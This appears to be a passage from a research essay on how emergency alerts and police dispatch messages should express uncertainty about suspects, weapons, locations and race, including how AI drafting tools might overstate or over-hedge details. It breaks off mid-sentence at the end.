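In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn report that students followed a computer's advice about salting significantly more often when its threshold was 20% than when it was 10%. This supports a cry-wolf effect, which they considered moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). But the computer with the 10% threshold also gave worse advice, because it recommended salting on nights when the salt cost more than it was likely to save. Students who ignored it may have been reacting to the bad advice more than to the false alarms.

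Warning less often didn't reliably solve the problem either. The 40% threshold produced the fewest false alarms, but compliance fell, probably because the computer gave no warning on nights when salting was sensible. Telling students the chance of freezing helped more, saving them an average of about $50 a night, compared with about $44 for moving from the 10% threshold to the best one.

Evidence from real warnings about the effects of false alarms is mixed. About 70% of American tornado warnings are false alarms, according to Fields. Gulacsik and colleagues cite research linking higher false-alarm rates to more tornado casualties, but Fields cites a 2019 study in which neither the number of warnings nor the share of false alarms predicted whether people protected themselves. This may be because people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. LeClerc cites hurricane research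 in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily said they would leave again.

Fields also reports that people who were more tired of tornado messages trusted forecasters more, and takes this as evidence against the fear of over-warning. That reading is doubtful because respondents were asked whether they trust forecasters less when warnings repeatedly fail, so agreement indicates lower trust. Unless Fields reversed the scores, the correlation means that people who were more tired of the messages trusted forecasters less.

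People can also turn alerts off. Sutton points to a national survey in which Texas had the highest opt-out rate. Texas also issues the most AMBER Alerts, often statewide. She acknowledges that nobody knows whether fatigue makes people opt out, and a pattern in one state is weak evidence. But the possible harm is serious, because a Texan who turns off WEAs because of irrelevant messages will also miss a wildfire warning while travelling in another state.

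Agencies can't avoid every false alarm without delaying or withholding some true ones. Martin Ritchey, who runs emergency communications for the Austin region, told KUT News that a late or missing message can be worse than a bad one. Mackie recommends telling people why a false alarm happened, because people who understand the reason usually still respond to later alerts after a single false alarm. Scanner apps that delete false posts without explanation don't give people that reason.

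### Corrections and all-clear messages

On 21 August 2025, the University of California, Davis, was training for an attack with many casualties. At 9:02 a.m. it sent an alert meant for a small group of emergency staff. According to UC Davis' *WarnMe Message Sent in Error*, other people appear to have received it through Nixle, an alerting service, and the text message lacked the word "drill", though a linked message identified the event as a drill.

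Basada reports in *UC Davis active shooter warning sent to students* that a text announced "ACTIVE SHOOTER on UC Davis Campus" and told people to "seek shelter and barricade". At 9:19, a second text explained that the first should have included the word "drill" and added, "No emergency on campus. DRILL only." UC Davis called the correction prompt, but it took 17 minutes. A recent graduate told CBS News that in such a situation "that is a long time".

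The first text had the firm tone that the training recommends, which probably made the mistake more frightening. A hedge such as "possible active shooter" would still have been false. The university needed to put "drill" in the text itself, because many people who see an order to barricade a door won't open a link first.

The correction was well written, since it stated that there was no emergency and explained the error. But the university sent it to employees and students through a different system, Aggie Alert. A parent or neighbour who received the first message through Nixle may not have received the correction.

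Messages can also arrive in the wrong order. In February 2026, days before the third anniversary of a shooting on campus, a Michigan State University employee clicked the wrong button during a routine test and sent thousands of people an alert about an "active violence incident". The State News (2026) reports that some people received the alert by phone or email after the correction had gone out. They would have had reason to think a new attack had started. Putting the time in every message would help readers tell which is current.

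A true alert needs a follow-up as well, because the sender rarely knows at the start how long the danger will last. *Are we safe yet?* (2025) tested follow-up messages on 815 residents of Portland, Oregon, using imagined alerts about an earthquake, a bomb threat and a wildfire. Some people received no follow-up, others learned only that the alert had expired or been cancelled, and a third group learned that the danger was over and what they could now do.

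Both kinds of follow-up reduced fear and anger and made the sender seem more credible and open. On many measures, people responded better when the message explained that the danger had passed than when it gave only the alert's status. A student who reads "The alert has expired" can't tell whether police have caught the gunman or the system has stopped showing the message. The experiment dealt with dangers that had ended, so the benefits may be smaller when an agency must admit that the danger never existed.

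### Can firm advice and open doubt work together?

A warning could tell people firmly what to do while stating plainly which facts are unknown. LeClerc's research includes the closest test of this combination. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, some students saw just a temperature forecast, some also saw the chance of freezing, and others saw the computer's advice without any odds. Students given the advice without odds ignored it so often that they did no better overall than those with only the forecast. On average, they stopped following it after three nights.

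In his next experiment, LeClerc explained the advice to some students, using either the arithmetic behind it or its long-term benefit. The explanations did not improve their trust or their overall results. He suggests that people disliked advice that assumed everyone would accept the same level of risk.

In the false-alarm experiment, students who saw the odds along with the advice made better decisions, trusted the forecasts more and followed the advice more closely than those who saw the advice alone. This contradicts the simplest version of the fear that admitting doubt makes people ignore instructions. Nearly all the gain in compliance came at the 20% and 30% thresholds, where the advice was reasonably good. At the other two thresholds, where the advice was poorer, knowing the odds hardly changed how closely students followed it.

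The evidence that people need the advice as well as the odds is weaker. Students who received both did better than students with only a forecast, but that experiment had no group with the odds alone. In an earlier conference paper, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, adding advice gave no improvement over the odds alone. This matters less for emergency alerts, which normally include instructions anyway. The more relevant finding for alerts is that stating the doubt didn't weaken the advice in LeClerc's game.

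The game was very different from an emergency. Students could think for as long as they liked, saw the result every night and risked only pretend money and a small cash prize. They also had a tested probability of freezing, but nobody has one for whether a frightened caller saw a gun. None of these experiments combined a firm instruction with a plain statement that a fact about a suspect was unknown.

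Most of the evidence also concerns natural hazards. A wrong tornado warning mainly harms the people who took shelter, while a wrong suspect description can harm a stranger in a grey hoodie, who has no say in how much risk the readers accept. Sutton's team did test messages about law enforcement incidents, and the Portland experiment included a bomb threat. But those experiments examined how complete a message was or how an alert ended, not whether readers would suspect the wrong person.

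Under the formula p > C ÷ L, the instruction and the description need different standards. Locking a door takes little effort and protects a student whatever the gunman is wearing, so a small chance of danger can justify a firm order. "Call 911 if you see a man in a grey hoodie" depends on whether the caller saw the colour correctly, and C includes an armed response to anyone who happens to match. An agency can tell students to lock their doors without hesitation while it is still checking the description.

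## Which doubtful details should an alert include?

After telling students to lock their doors, the sender still has to decide how to describe the man outside. A caller may have given his height, age and clothes and guessed that he was armed, and any of these details could be wrong. Whether a detail belongs in the alert depends on how likely it is to be right, how many other people it fits and what readers might do because of it.

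### How accurate witnesses are

In 2003 a man fatally attacked Sweden's foreign minister, Anna Lindh. Security cameras had filmed him minutes earlier, so researchers could compare witnesses' descriptions with his appearance. *I saw the man who killed Anna Lindh!* (2013) examines the descriptions 29 witnesses gave police over the following month. The witnesses got 42% of the details wrong and were unreliable about clothes and basic features such as height and age.

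Earlier studies of police files found witnesses more reliable. For example, people who saw armed bank robberies generally described the robbers accurately but gave few details that could identify anyone. The Lindh witnesses had up to a month to forget or to hear other people's accounts, while an emergency caller may still be looking at the man. The 42% figure therefore shows how inaccurate descriptions can be, but it is not an error rate for emergency calls.

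After the media published pictures of Lindh's attacker, witnesses described his clothes more fully and accurately, but their descriptions of his other features did not improve. They may have been repeating what they had seen in the news. Similarly, if an alert mentions a grey hoodie, later callers who report that colour may have got it from the alert, and software that counts them as independent witnesses will overstate the evidence.

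Reports of weapons are harder to check, because police files don't usually include a photograph showing whether the man was armed. Simpson and Orosco (2021), in *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service*, used a rougher method. For 515,155 calls to police in Chandler, Arizona, they compared the category that dispatch first gave the call with the one that officers entered at the end. The two matched for 80% of calls that began as "weapon" and for only 51% of those that began as "assault".

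The 80% match rate doesn't show how often callers who report a gun are right. Some officers may never have updated the category, and a match doesn't show that anyone found a weapon. Burglary calls also matched 80% of the time, but only 73% of those matching calls led to a burglary report, or about 58% of all burglary calls. Simpson and Orosco didn't check how many matching weapons calls led to a weapons report.

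### Distance, stress and a visible weapon

Even a confident witness may be much less reliable if she saw the suspect from far away. *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* reanalyses an experiment in which 3,762 people saw someone at a simulated distance of 3, 10 or 20 metres and then looked for that person in a lineup. At 3 metres, people who confidently picked a suspect were right about 97% of the time. At 20 metres, they were right 63% of the time, although only 19 of the 1,194 people tested at that distance confidently picked a suspect.

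Davis and Peterson (2022), in *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship*, likewise found that confidence was a poorer guide to accuracy at long distances but not at moderate ones. Distance can also make people less careful. According to *Line-Up Image Position in Simultaneous and Sequential Line-Ups*, witnesses of all ages were more willing to pick someone from a lineup when they had seen the target person from farther away.

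These percentages are for recognising faces, and a hoodie is visible from much farther away, so they don't apply to alerts. They are still a reason for call-takers to ask "How far away are you?" as well as "Are you sure?", and drafting software could keep the stated distance beside the description.

A visible weapon may also make descriptions worse, but recent experiments have made this effect look less dependable. Psychologists call it the weapon-focus effect and have long attributed it to witnesses looking at the weapon instead of the person holding it. *Revisiting the role of attention in the “weapon focus effect”* (Körner, Faul and Nuthmann, 2023) tracked people's eyes as they watched a video of a robbery and found no sign that they looked at the robber less when he held a gun than when he held a phone.

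The team then tried to produce the largest effect it could. In *Is a knife the same as a plunger?* (2024), 162 people watched a woman rob a man while holding a knife, a water bottle or a plunger. They saw her for 12 seconds. Earlier research had suggested that the effect would be strongest with a female robber, a knife, threatening behaviour and a view of about that length. The object she held did not affect how well people remembered her appearance. When the team ran the experiment online, the knife did impair memory, but only if the video had sound.

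Körner and colleagues also describe two reviews of earlier experiments that support the effect. These reviews found that harmless but unexpected objects impair memory about as much as weapons do, and individual studies have used a raw chicken and a stalk of celery. Stress has impaired memory in experiments that managed to cause it, but researchers can't ethically frighten volunteers as much as a real robber would. A victim at gunpoint may therefore remember less than these experiments suggest. The evidence is too mixed for software to rate every description as less reliable just because the witness saw a weapon.

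### When a true detail identifies nobody

*Eyewitness Memory for Person Identification*, which reviews research on witnesses' descriptions, notes that they often apply to many people. "Male, average build" may be true and still fit half the men on a station platform. Witnesses usually mention sex, age, height, build, race, hair colour and clothing, and they rarely mention facial features. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* suggests that facial features may be more helpful for catching a suspect, but a dispatcher can't pass on features that no witness reported.

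A simple ratio measures how much a detail helps:

usefulness = chance that the suspect fits the reported detail ÷ share of bystanders who fit it

Suppose witnesses are right about a person's sex 98% of the time and half the bystanders are men. "Male" has a usefulness of about 2 (98% divided by 50%). If a witness is only 60% likely to be right about an orange jacket, but 1% of bystanders are wearing one, the jacket has a usefulness of 60 (60% divided by 1%). A doubtful detail can therefore be far more useful than a reliable one, and a system that kept only its most reliable details would tend to produce descriptions that fit many people.

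Ranges involve the same trade-off. *The Impact of Suspect Descriptions in University Crime Reports on Racial Bias* (Fa-Kaji, Cheng and Hebl, 2019) includes a description, modelled on real campus alerts, of a man aged 18 to 25, of medium build, between 5'8" and 6'1", in jeans and a grey shirt. Roughly half of American men are in that height range. A wider range is more likely to include the suspect, but it also matches more of the people near him.

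| Detail | How far it narrows a search | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | By about half in most places | Throughout the search |
| Age and height | Little, if the range is wide | Throughout the search |
| Build | Hardly at all if "medium", more if extreme | Throughout the search |
| Hair | Depends on the colour and style | Until he covers, cuts or dyes it |
| Clothing | A lot if unusual, little if it's a dark hoodie | Until he takes it off |
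| Race | Depends on who else is in the area | Throughout the search |
| Weapon | Hardly at all if he has hidden it | Until he drops it or passes it on |

The right-hand column affects where a detail belongs. A clothing colour can help officers in a patrol car two minutes away, but it may mislead officers who read the same BOLO three days later. Unlike everything else in the table, a weapon matters because it affects how officers should approach the man, and it seldom helps them find him.

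### What happens when details combine

Suppose a search area holds 400 people, one of them the suspect. The witness reports each detail correctly 80% of the time, and 5% of the other 399 people share it. If she got the detail wrong, the suspect doesn't match the alert. For a description with k independent details:

chance that a given match is the suspect = 0.8ᵏ ÷ (0.8ᵏ + 399 × 0.05ᵏ)

| Details in the alert | Average number of innocent matches | Chance that a given match is the suspect | Chance that the description rules him out |
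|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4% | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 91% | 49% |

If an alert includes one detail, officers who stop someone who matches will almost always have the wrong person. Adding a second detail rules out 19 of the 20 innocent people, but officers will then miss the suspect more than a third of the time. With three details, officers can be fairly sure that anyone who matches is the suspect, but there is an even chance that the suspect won't match.

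If officers look at everyone who fits at least one of two details, instead of requiring both, they miss the suspect only 4% of the time, but they also look at about 39 innocent people. That may be acceptable for someone watching a station's cameras but not for officers with guns drawn. Writers can't control which method readers use, so a writer who adds a doubtful third detail should expect some readers to treat it as a requirement.

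Real details are seldom independent. If most people in grey hoodies also wear jeans, adding "jeans" rules out few of them. A witness's mistakes can also occur together, because someone who was too far away to judge the colour was probably too far away to judge the height. In the extreme case, where the witness gets both details right or both wrong, two details rule the suspect out only 20% of the time, instead of the 36% expected if the mistakes were independent.

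### The point at which a detail is worth including

The calculation so far treats every match alike, but some mistakes do much more harm than others. Let p be the chance that a detail is right. B is the benefit of including it if it is right, and C is the cost of including it if it is wrong, both compared with leaving it out. Including the detail is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Expanding the right-hand side gives pB > C − pC. Moving the terms with p to the left gives p(B + C) > C, so the rule becomes:

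p > C ÷ (B + C)

This rule differs from the one for precautions such as locking a door, which burden people whether or not the danger is real, because including a doubtful detail does harm only if the detail is wrong. The numbers below are invented, and only the ratio of B to C matters.

| Detail and reader | B | C | Include if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible gun, to officers | 10 | 5 | 33% |
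| Hoodie colour, to officers | 3 | 2 | 40% |
| Suspect's name, to officers | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Suspect's name, to the public | 5 | 95 | 95% |

A wrong colour wastes time, may let the suspect through and puts some strangers at risk of being stopped. With a wrong name, all the harm falls on one identifiable person, and a correction won't reach everyone who read the alert. Officers can check a name against a photograph or an address before acting, so alerts sent only to them can include less certain names. If a victim names her former husband, that may be certain enough even for a public alert, but a name that speech recognition picked out of a noisy radio call almost certainly won't be.

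Few people could put a number on B or C, but a police chief probably has a view on how many false reports to accept for each true one. At the threshold, that ratio equals B ÷ C. A threshold of 33% therefore means accepting two false gun reports for each true one, and a threshold of 95% means accepting one wrongly named person for every 19 correctly named.

The answer can depend heavily on those judgements. Suppose the gun in the pharmacy call is 60% likely to be real. The alert should mention it if a false report does half as much harm as a true one does good, or if the two are equal, which puts the threshold at 50%. If a false report does twice as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold is 67% and the alert should leave the gun out. Better estimates of p, which are hard to get from a model, wouldn't settle how to weigh the harm against the good.

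Sometimes the best choice is to wait. If replaying the call takes ten seconds and could move p from 60% to 20% or 90%, a dispatcher should usually replay it before naming anyone. If the doubtful detail is a gun, she might warn the officers first and replay the call while they drive.

### Does leaving out a possible weapon endanger officers?

Many officers would object to any rule that lets a dispatcher, let alone software, leave out a report of a gun. A missing report can get an officer killed, although Taylor's simulator results suggest that a false one can get an unarmed man shot. Leaving out the report can also mislead officers. If a centre normally passes on weapon reports, officers who hear nothing may assume that the caller saw no weapon.

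This is a good argument for a low threshold. Officers who hear of a possible gun can park farther away, wait for a second car or speak to the man from behind cover. These precautions also protect him if they give everyone more time. The more an agency trains its officers to respond this way, the higher B is and the lower C is.

The threshold for including a detail should still be above zero. Suppose a centre passes on every hint of a weapon, and 10% of those hints are right. Nine in ten warnings will be false, and officers who notice will start to discount all of them, including the one from a caller who can see a rifle. Some of the false warnings will also do harm before officers learn to ignore them.

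The objection also doesn't justify removing the caller's doubt. For a dispatch text, the sensible default is to mention a weapon that the caller plausibly saw and give her reason for doubting it. Stating the doubt should reduce C, although nobody has measured by how much.

In a public alert, the agency can mention the possible gun, which gives students a reason to stay inside, and leave out a doubtful description of the man until it knows more.

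### Should a vague description mention race?

American colleges have argued for more than a decade about whether alerts should include a suspect's race. A federal law, the Clery Act, requires colleges to warn students promptly about certain crimes, but as Fa-Kaji and colleagues note, it gives no guidelines for describing suspects. In 2015, 13 of the 14 universities in the Big Ten, a group of mostly large public universities, included race in all their alerts, according to MPR News' *U of M to limit race, ethnicity in crime descriptions* (2015). The exception, Maryland, decided case by case, and Minnesota was about to do the same.

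The University of Minnesota changed its crime alerts after pressure from a student group. It would now describe a suspect only if there was "sufficient detail that would help identify a specific individual or group", according to TIME's *University of Minnesota Drops Racial Descriptions From Crime Alerts*. San Diego State later adopted a similar policy of leaving out race unless there is "enough identifiable information", the conservative site Campus Reform reports in *SDSU changes policy on suspect race descriptions*.

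Virginia Commonwealth University tried a compromise by taking race out of its email alerts but keeping it in a full description on a linked page, according to Campus Safety's *VCU Removes Suspect Descriptions from Email Crime Alerts*. Few people in the AMBER Alert trial clicked a link, so for most readers this probably amounts to leaving race out.

Supporters of including race can point out that witnesses regularly report few other details that a suspect can't change as easily as a jacket. Without race, a description fits more people, and students may watch for the wrong man. Substitutes such as "medium complexion" fit people of several races and so narrow the search less. Fa-Kaji and colleagues, who favour leaving race out of vague reports, cite scholars who argue that avoiding it can hinder police investigations.

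Opponents point to alerts in which race is nearly the only detail. Inside Higher Ed reports that students at Louisiana State University rallied against one that described a "black male wearing dark hoodie", which they said turned all Black men into targets. At Yale, a campus police officer detained a New York Times columnist's son at gunpoint because he was Black and matched a vague description, according to Higher Ed Dive.

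The matching calculation helps explain why both sides have a point. Suppose that 10% of the people in the 400-person area are Black and that the witness is 90% likely to be right about the suspect's race. The suspect is then nine times as likely as any given bystander to fit "Black", so the detail narrows the search. But it also fits about 40 innocent people, and each person who matches has only about a 2% chance of being the suspect. Race narrows a search most where few people share the suspect's race, and there the suspicion falls on a small group whose members are already easy to pick out.

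The inclusion rule needs another term to handle this. Innocent people who match bear a cost even if the witness was right, and so does the wider group if the alert reinforces a stereotype. If K is the cost of including a detail whether it is right or wrong, the threshold becomes:

p > (C + K) ÷ (B + C)

When K is at least as large as B, the threshold reaches 100%, and the detail isn't worth sending however accurate it is. The Louisiana State description could have failed this test even if it was entirely correct.

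There is little evidence on the size of B. Fa-Kaji and colleagues collected 237 crime reports from the University of California, which described 353 suspects and gave a race for about 70% of them. They found no significant link between stating race and catching the suspect. Their estimate is far too imprecise to support their suggestion that including race may have no upside, as its standard error is more than 400 times the size of the effect. Reports that gave other information, such as how the suspect was travelling, were more likely to concern someone police had caught, but that may only be because police knew more about those cases.

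The team also tested one part of K. About 440 American adults read a crime report in which the suspect was Black, white or of no stated race. Those who read about a Black suspect scored higher on two measures of racial bias than those whose report gave no race. They were also less willing to fund a Black student association (3.5 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7). Their answers didn't differ significantly from those of the white-suspect group, so mentioning any race may have been enough to bring stereotypes to mind. The effects were small, but they followed a single report, and students receive many. More than half the California descriptions that gave a race were of Black suspects.

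Julian Nyarko, a law professor who studied police posts on Facebook, argues that police should at least have to explain the benefit of including a suspect's race. He expects that they could do so only in very narrow circumstances (Stanford Law School, *Stanford’s Julian Nyarko Researches Effects of Calling Out Black Suspects*, 2022).

This analysis supports policies like Minnesota's, because including race helps most and harms least when other details have already narrowed the search. Adding race to the two independent details in the earlier example raises the chance that a given match is the suspect from 39% to 85%. It also cuts the average number of innocent matches from one to 0.1, compared with 40 when race is the only detail. However, the description then rules out the suspect 42% of the time instead of 36%.

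People can disagree about what counts as "sufficient detail". In October 2020, police at Loyola University New Orleans described a suspect as a Black man about six feet tall, with a slim build, a grey tank top and grey shorts. The Maroon's *LUPD’s use of suspect descriptions brings controversy* (2021) reports that some students and professors considered such descriptions racial profiling. For the first hour, the matching grey clothes might have distinguished him from other people. By the next morning he had probably changed, leaving only his sex, race, height and build to identify him. A drafting system that checked for sufficient detail only once would keep race in every later version of that alert, so the system should check again whenever someone updates or resends an alert.

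## How should suspect features, locations and threat levels be worded?

A doubtful detail that is likely enough to be worth sending can be worded in several ways. If a caller saw something that might be a knife, the alert could read "caller reports knife", "object in hand", "possible knife" or "not known if armed". All of these fit on a phone screen, but they give readers different information, and some are more likely to lose their meaning when a dispatcher repeats them from memory.

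Researchers have directly tested how complete a warning should be, but they have hardly compared ways of wording suspect features, locations or threat levels. In *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts*, Sutton (2025) reports a repeat of her team's trial of standardised warnings, with 1,676 people in five cities. Some of the messages were about suspects at large, and the standardised versions again did better than current practice. But in the original trial, with 973 New Yorkers, the standardised versions didn't make people any readier to decide what to do, and the police messages didn't describe a suspect or mention a weapon. Most recommendations about wording such details are therefore inferences from related experiments, and some are untested.

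### Forms of wording compared

| Form | Example | Characters | What it gives the reader | What is left if someone shortens it | Evidence for using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | "caller reports knife" | 20 | The source, but not how sure he was | "knife" | Inferred |
| Observation in place of inference | "object in hand" | 14 | What the witness saw | "object" | Inferred |
| Coarser true description | "dark hoodie" | 11 | Less than "navy hoodie", with less risk of error | "hoodie" | Inferred |
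| Probability word | "possible knife" | 14 | That there is doubt, but not how much | "knife" | Inferred |
| Number | "60% chance of knife" | 19 | How much doubt there is, if the estimate is sound | "knife" | Inferred |
| Explicit unknown | "not known if armed" | 18 | That nobody has settled the question | Nothing, or "armed" | Untested |
| Time stamp | "seen 9:00 PM" | 12 | How old the sighting is | "seen" | Tested directly, but only as part of a complete message |
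| Coded field | "Possible" in a certainty field | 0 in the text | Nothing, unless the screen shows the field | Nothing | Untested |

"Possible knife" expresses doubt through a single word. If a hurried dispatcher drops that word, "knife" still sounds like a complete report. Changing "object in hand" to "knife" requires adding a claim. Language models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them in most of the tests by Belem and colleagues, so wording without a removable qualifier should hold up better, though nobody has compared the two.

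"Object in hand" might also lead officers to ask what the man is holding and look harder. Weapon warnings may have discouraged that question in the experiments by Johnson and colleagues. But dispatchers seldom mention objects that don't matter, so an officer on the way to an assault will probably picture a weapon anyway.

Attributing a detail to its source gives the officer someone to phone back. Probability words are weaker because readers interpret terms like "possible" very differently, and a numerical probability needs a sound estimate, which nobody has for a glimpse in the street. "Not known if armed" is clear and accurate, but radio static could cut it to "armed", so it is worth sending as text too.

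A sensible default combines several forms, as in "object in hand, caller says 'might be a knife'", which takes 46 characters. The order matters because the first half is still true if someone cuts the second.

### What the official certainty codes cover

*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the international standards body OASIS, defines the standard format for official warnings. The format lets senders use one message for phones, sirens, broadcasters and road signs, and requires them to give each event one of five certainty codes.

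| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Observed | Somebody has determined that the event has happened or is under way |
| Likely | The probability is above about 50% |
| Possible | The probability is about 50% or less |
| Unlikely | The probability is close to zero |
| Unknown | The sender doesn't know how certain the event is |

These are coarse categories. An event with a 51% chance and one with a 99% chance can both be "Likely".

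The top certainty code was originally "Very Likely", which didn't suit an event that had already happened, such as an earthquake. In *Proposed amendment to &lt;certainty&gt; values*, a message to the standard's mailing list, Art proposed "Observed" for events that a credible source had reported. The adopted definition of "Observed", "determined to have occurred or to be ongoing", sounds stricter. One phone call about a stabbing could meet Art's definition, but a careful sender would want to check the report before applying the adopted one.

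The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2023) requires a WEA for an imminent threat to be coded Observed or Likely. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that even a small chance of meeting a gunman justifies locking a door. An agency that puts the chance at 30% can't send this kind of WEA on that basis, though it could send a campus text. It could arguably base the WEA on the police search instead, because the search is Observed even if the gunman is only Possible. AMBER Alerts follow separate criteria, which include a confirmed abduction and enough descriptive information to make an immediate broadcast useful.

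The code applies to the event, not to each detail about it. If police have confirmed an assault, the right code is Observed, even when the only evidence of a knife is one caller's guess. A drafting model that worded every detail firmly because the event was coded Observed would produce "armed with a knife". Developers should prevent the event's code from determining how its details are worded. This recommendation is untested but follows from the definitions.

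Recipients probably never see the certainty code. A technical standard from the European telecoms body ETSI (2022) turns the combination of codes into a number sent with the alert. An extreme and immediate threat gets 4371 if it is Observed and 4372 if it is Likely. A phone could therefore distinguish the two, but ETSI puts both in the same "Extreme" class, and its table has no instruction to display the difference. The US rules require a WEA to include the event type, area, recommended action, expiry time and sending agency, but not the certainty. Any doubt the public needs to know about therefore has to be in the alert's text.

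Codes could be more useful for dispatchers. The OASIS format lets senders define extra fields, so an agency could attach "weapon: inferred, one caller" to a message, though the receiving software would have to recognise the field. Gillooly proposed a similar field for doubt in CAD. The OASIS format also has a "Draft" status for messages that nobody should act on yet, which would suit AI-written text until a person approves it.

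### Features: what the witness saw and what she guessed

Callers mix observation and guesswork. "He was drunk, about thirty, looked like he'd just robbed somebody" may rest on a single observation that the caller hasn't mentioned. If the call-taker asks what the caller saw, the answer might be "he was staggering and shouting". That is more useful to officers than "drunk", because a man with dangerously low blood sugar can behave the same way.

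A drafting system that works from a finished transcript can't question the witness, but it can mark "drunk" as a guess and prompt the call-taker to follow up. The alert should start with what the witness saw and include a guess only if it would change what officers do. This advice is inferred from the research on certainty distortion, and nobody has tested it on suspect descriptions.

An observation can still mislead without its context, as the mention of suitcases in Cambridge did. When a witness offers an innocent explanation, the alert to officers should include it.

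A coarser description is safer than a specific guess, but it narrows the search less. Suppose a suspect's hoodie is 50% likely to be navy and 95% likely to be dark, while 3% of people nearby wear navy hoodies and 15% wear dark ones. Dividing each likelihood by the share of people who match shows how far the detail narrows the search, giving about 17 for "navy" (50 divided by 3) and 6 for "dark" (95 divided by 15). But officers who looked only for navy would miss the suspect half the time, compared with one time in 20 if they looked for any dark hoodie. The case for "navy" is even weaker at night, because few people can tell it from black under a street light.

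"Dark, maybe navy" would keep both possibilities and may be the best choice for officers in daylight, but the next person to repeat it might say only "navy".

Sutton gives a template for missing-person alerts with fields for age, race, gender, hair colour, name and clothing, but none for doubt. That may be reasonable when a mother is describing her son, but a witness may have only glimpsed a suspect running past a shop window. A system that reused the template for suspects would need a field for "not seen clearly", which is also untested.

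### Locations: last seen where, when and going which way

"Last seen about 9:00 PM going toward the station" stays true whatever the suspect does next, unlike "at the station," which describes where he is now. Sutton's missing-person template also uses "LAST SEEN" with a place and a time. Researchers have tested complete messages of this kind, but not the "last seen" wording by itself, so its use for suspects is an inference.

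Alerts should give clock times, because a phrase like "five minutes ago" becomes inaccurate as soon as someone sends it, and phone networks repeat alerts after that. In a draft order on the alert system, the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), cites 2021 filings in which AT&T reported repeating Wireless Emergency Alerts once a minute and T-Mobile reported repeating a test message six times at five-minute intervals. US rules also require phones to keep an alert for at least 24 hours unless the user deletes it, so someone could read "five minutes ago" the next morning.

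The search area should grow with the age of the sighting. The farthest a man can have gone is:

distance = speed × time since he was last seen

The area he could be in is π × distance², so doubling the time quadruples the area.

| Minutes since the sighting | Farthest distance at 3 mph (walking) | Area | Farthest distance at 6 mph (running) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 miles | 0.2 square miles | 0.5 miles | 0.8 square miles |
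| 10 | 0.5 miles | 0.8 square miles | 1 mile | 3.1 square miles |
| 20 | 1 mile | 3.1 square miles | 2 miles | 12.6 square miles |

These are upper limits for someone on foot, since streets bend and people stop. They are useless if he catches a train.

A wider area also makes his description less useful. In the earlier example of 400 people and two independent details, a person who matched had a 39% chance of being the suspect. If the area quadruples and people are spread evenly, it holds 1,600 people. About four of them match by coincidence, and the chance falls to 14%, so officers have much less reason to stop someone who fits the description.

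A suspect's direction of travel goes out of date fastest. If he stays within 45 degrees either side of his original heading, officers need to search only a quarter of the circle around where he was last seen, but a single turn at a corner puts him outside it. Software could remove the direction after a set time or show how old it is. No study has established what that time should be.

A public alert should describe the area by streets and landmarks, as Sutton recommends, because few people know whether they are within a mile of a given shop. The sender should also draw the target area to cover where the suspect could be when people read the message, which may be several minutes after the last sighting.

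### Threat: weapon seen, reported, inferred or unknown

"Armed" can describe a man an officer saw holding a rifle or a man who had his hand in his pocket. A drafting system should distinguish between the following cases.

| What the evidence is | Wording for officers | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon seen: the caller watched him hold a kitchen knife | "Caller saw kitchen knife in right hand" | "Armed and dangerous" |
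| Weapon reported: a neighbour told the caller about a gun | "Neighbour told caller he has a gun. Caller has not seen it" | "Caller saw gun" |
| Weapon inferred: the caller saw an object, a bulge or a gesture | "Object in hand, caller says 'might be a knife'" | "Armed with knife" |
| No information: nobody has mentioned a weapon | "Not known if armed" | "Unarmed" |

Even a weapon that the caller saw may be fake. In the Tamir Rice case, "looks like a pistol, caller thinks it's probably fake" would have been short enough for a radio call.

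An empty weapon field can mean that the call-taker never asked, that the caller didn't know, or that the caller saw that the suspect's hands were empty. If software fills the blank with "none", it merges these cases, and a model that summarises the record may then write "unarmed". The field needs separate values for "not asked", "caller doesn't know" and "caller saw no weapon".

A short calculation shows why even "caller saw no weapon" can't become "unarmed". Let a be the share of suspects in similar calls who have a weapon, and r the chance that a caller notices and reports one. If callers never report a weapon that isn't there, then:

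chance he is armed when none is reported = a(1 − r) ÷ (a(1 − r) + 1 − a)

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of suspects have a weapon and callers report half of those weapons. When no weapon is reported, the chance that the suspect has one is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11%. The lack of a report nearly halves the risk but does not remove it. A caller with a clear view would notice more weapons.

The division into four cases is an inference. Nobody has tested whether officers make better decisions when they hear "object in hand" instead of "possible knife", and given the stakes, that experiment should come before most others.

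### One call worked through

In an invented example, a man phones 911 at 9:05 PM from outside a shop on Mill Street in Riverton. He says someone attacked a shop worker and describes the attacker: "Dark hoodie, maybe navy, something in his hand, might be a knife, went toward the station five minutes ago."

An overconfident system might send officers this draft:

> Male, navy hoodie, armed with knife, at train station.

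It is only 54 characters long, and it states every doubtful detail as fact. It replaces the part of the colour description the caller was sure of with his guess, and it puts the man at a place he was only heading towards.

A system that has learned to hedge everything might produce this:

> Possible male suspect, possibly wearing a possibly navy hoodie, possibly armed with a possible knife, possibly near the station. All details unconfirmed.

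This draft uses "possible" or "possibly" six times in 153 characters, and it is less accurate than it looks. The caller was sure the attacker was a man in a dark hoodie, so the hedges on "male" and "wearing" cast doubt on the best information in the call. The draft also omits how long ago the suspect was seen, which officers need to know.

A better version for responders is about the same length, at 158 characters:

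> Assault, 12 Mill St. One caller saw an object in a man's hand that "might be a knife". He wore a dark hoodie and was last seen about 9:00 PM going toward the station. His location is now unknown.

At 9:10 PM an officer at the shop confirms the attack, so the agency can code the event as Observed and send a WEA:

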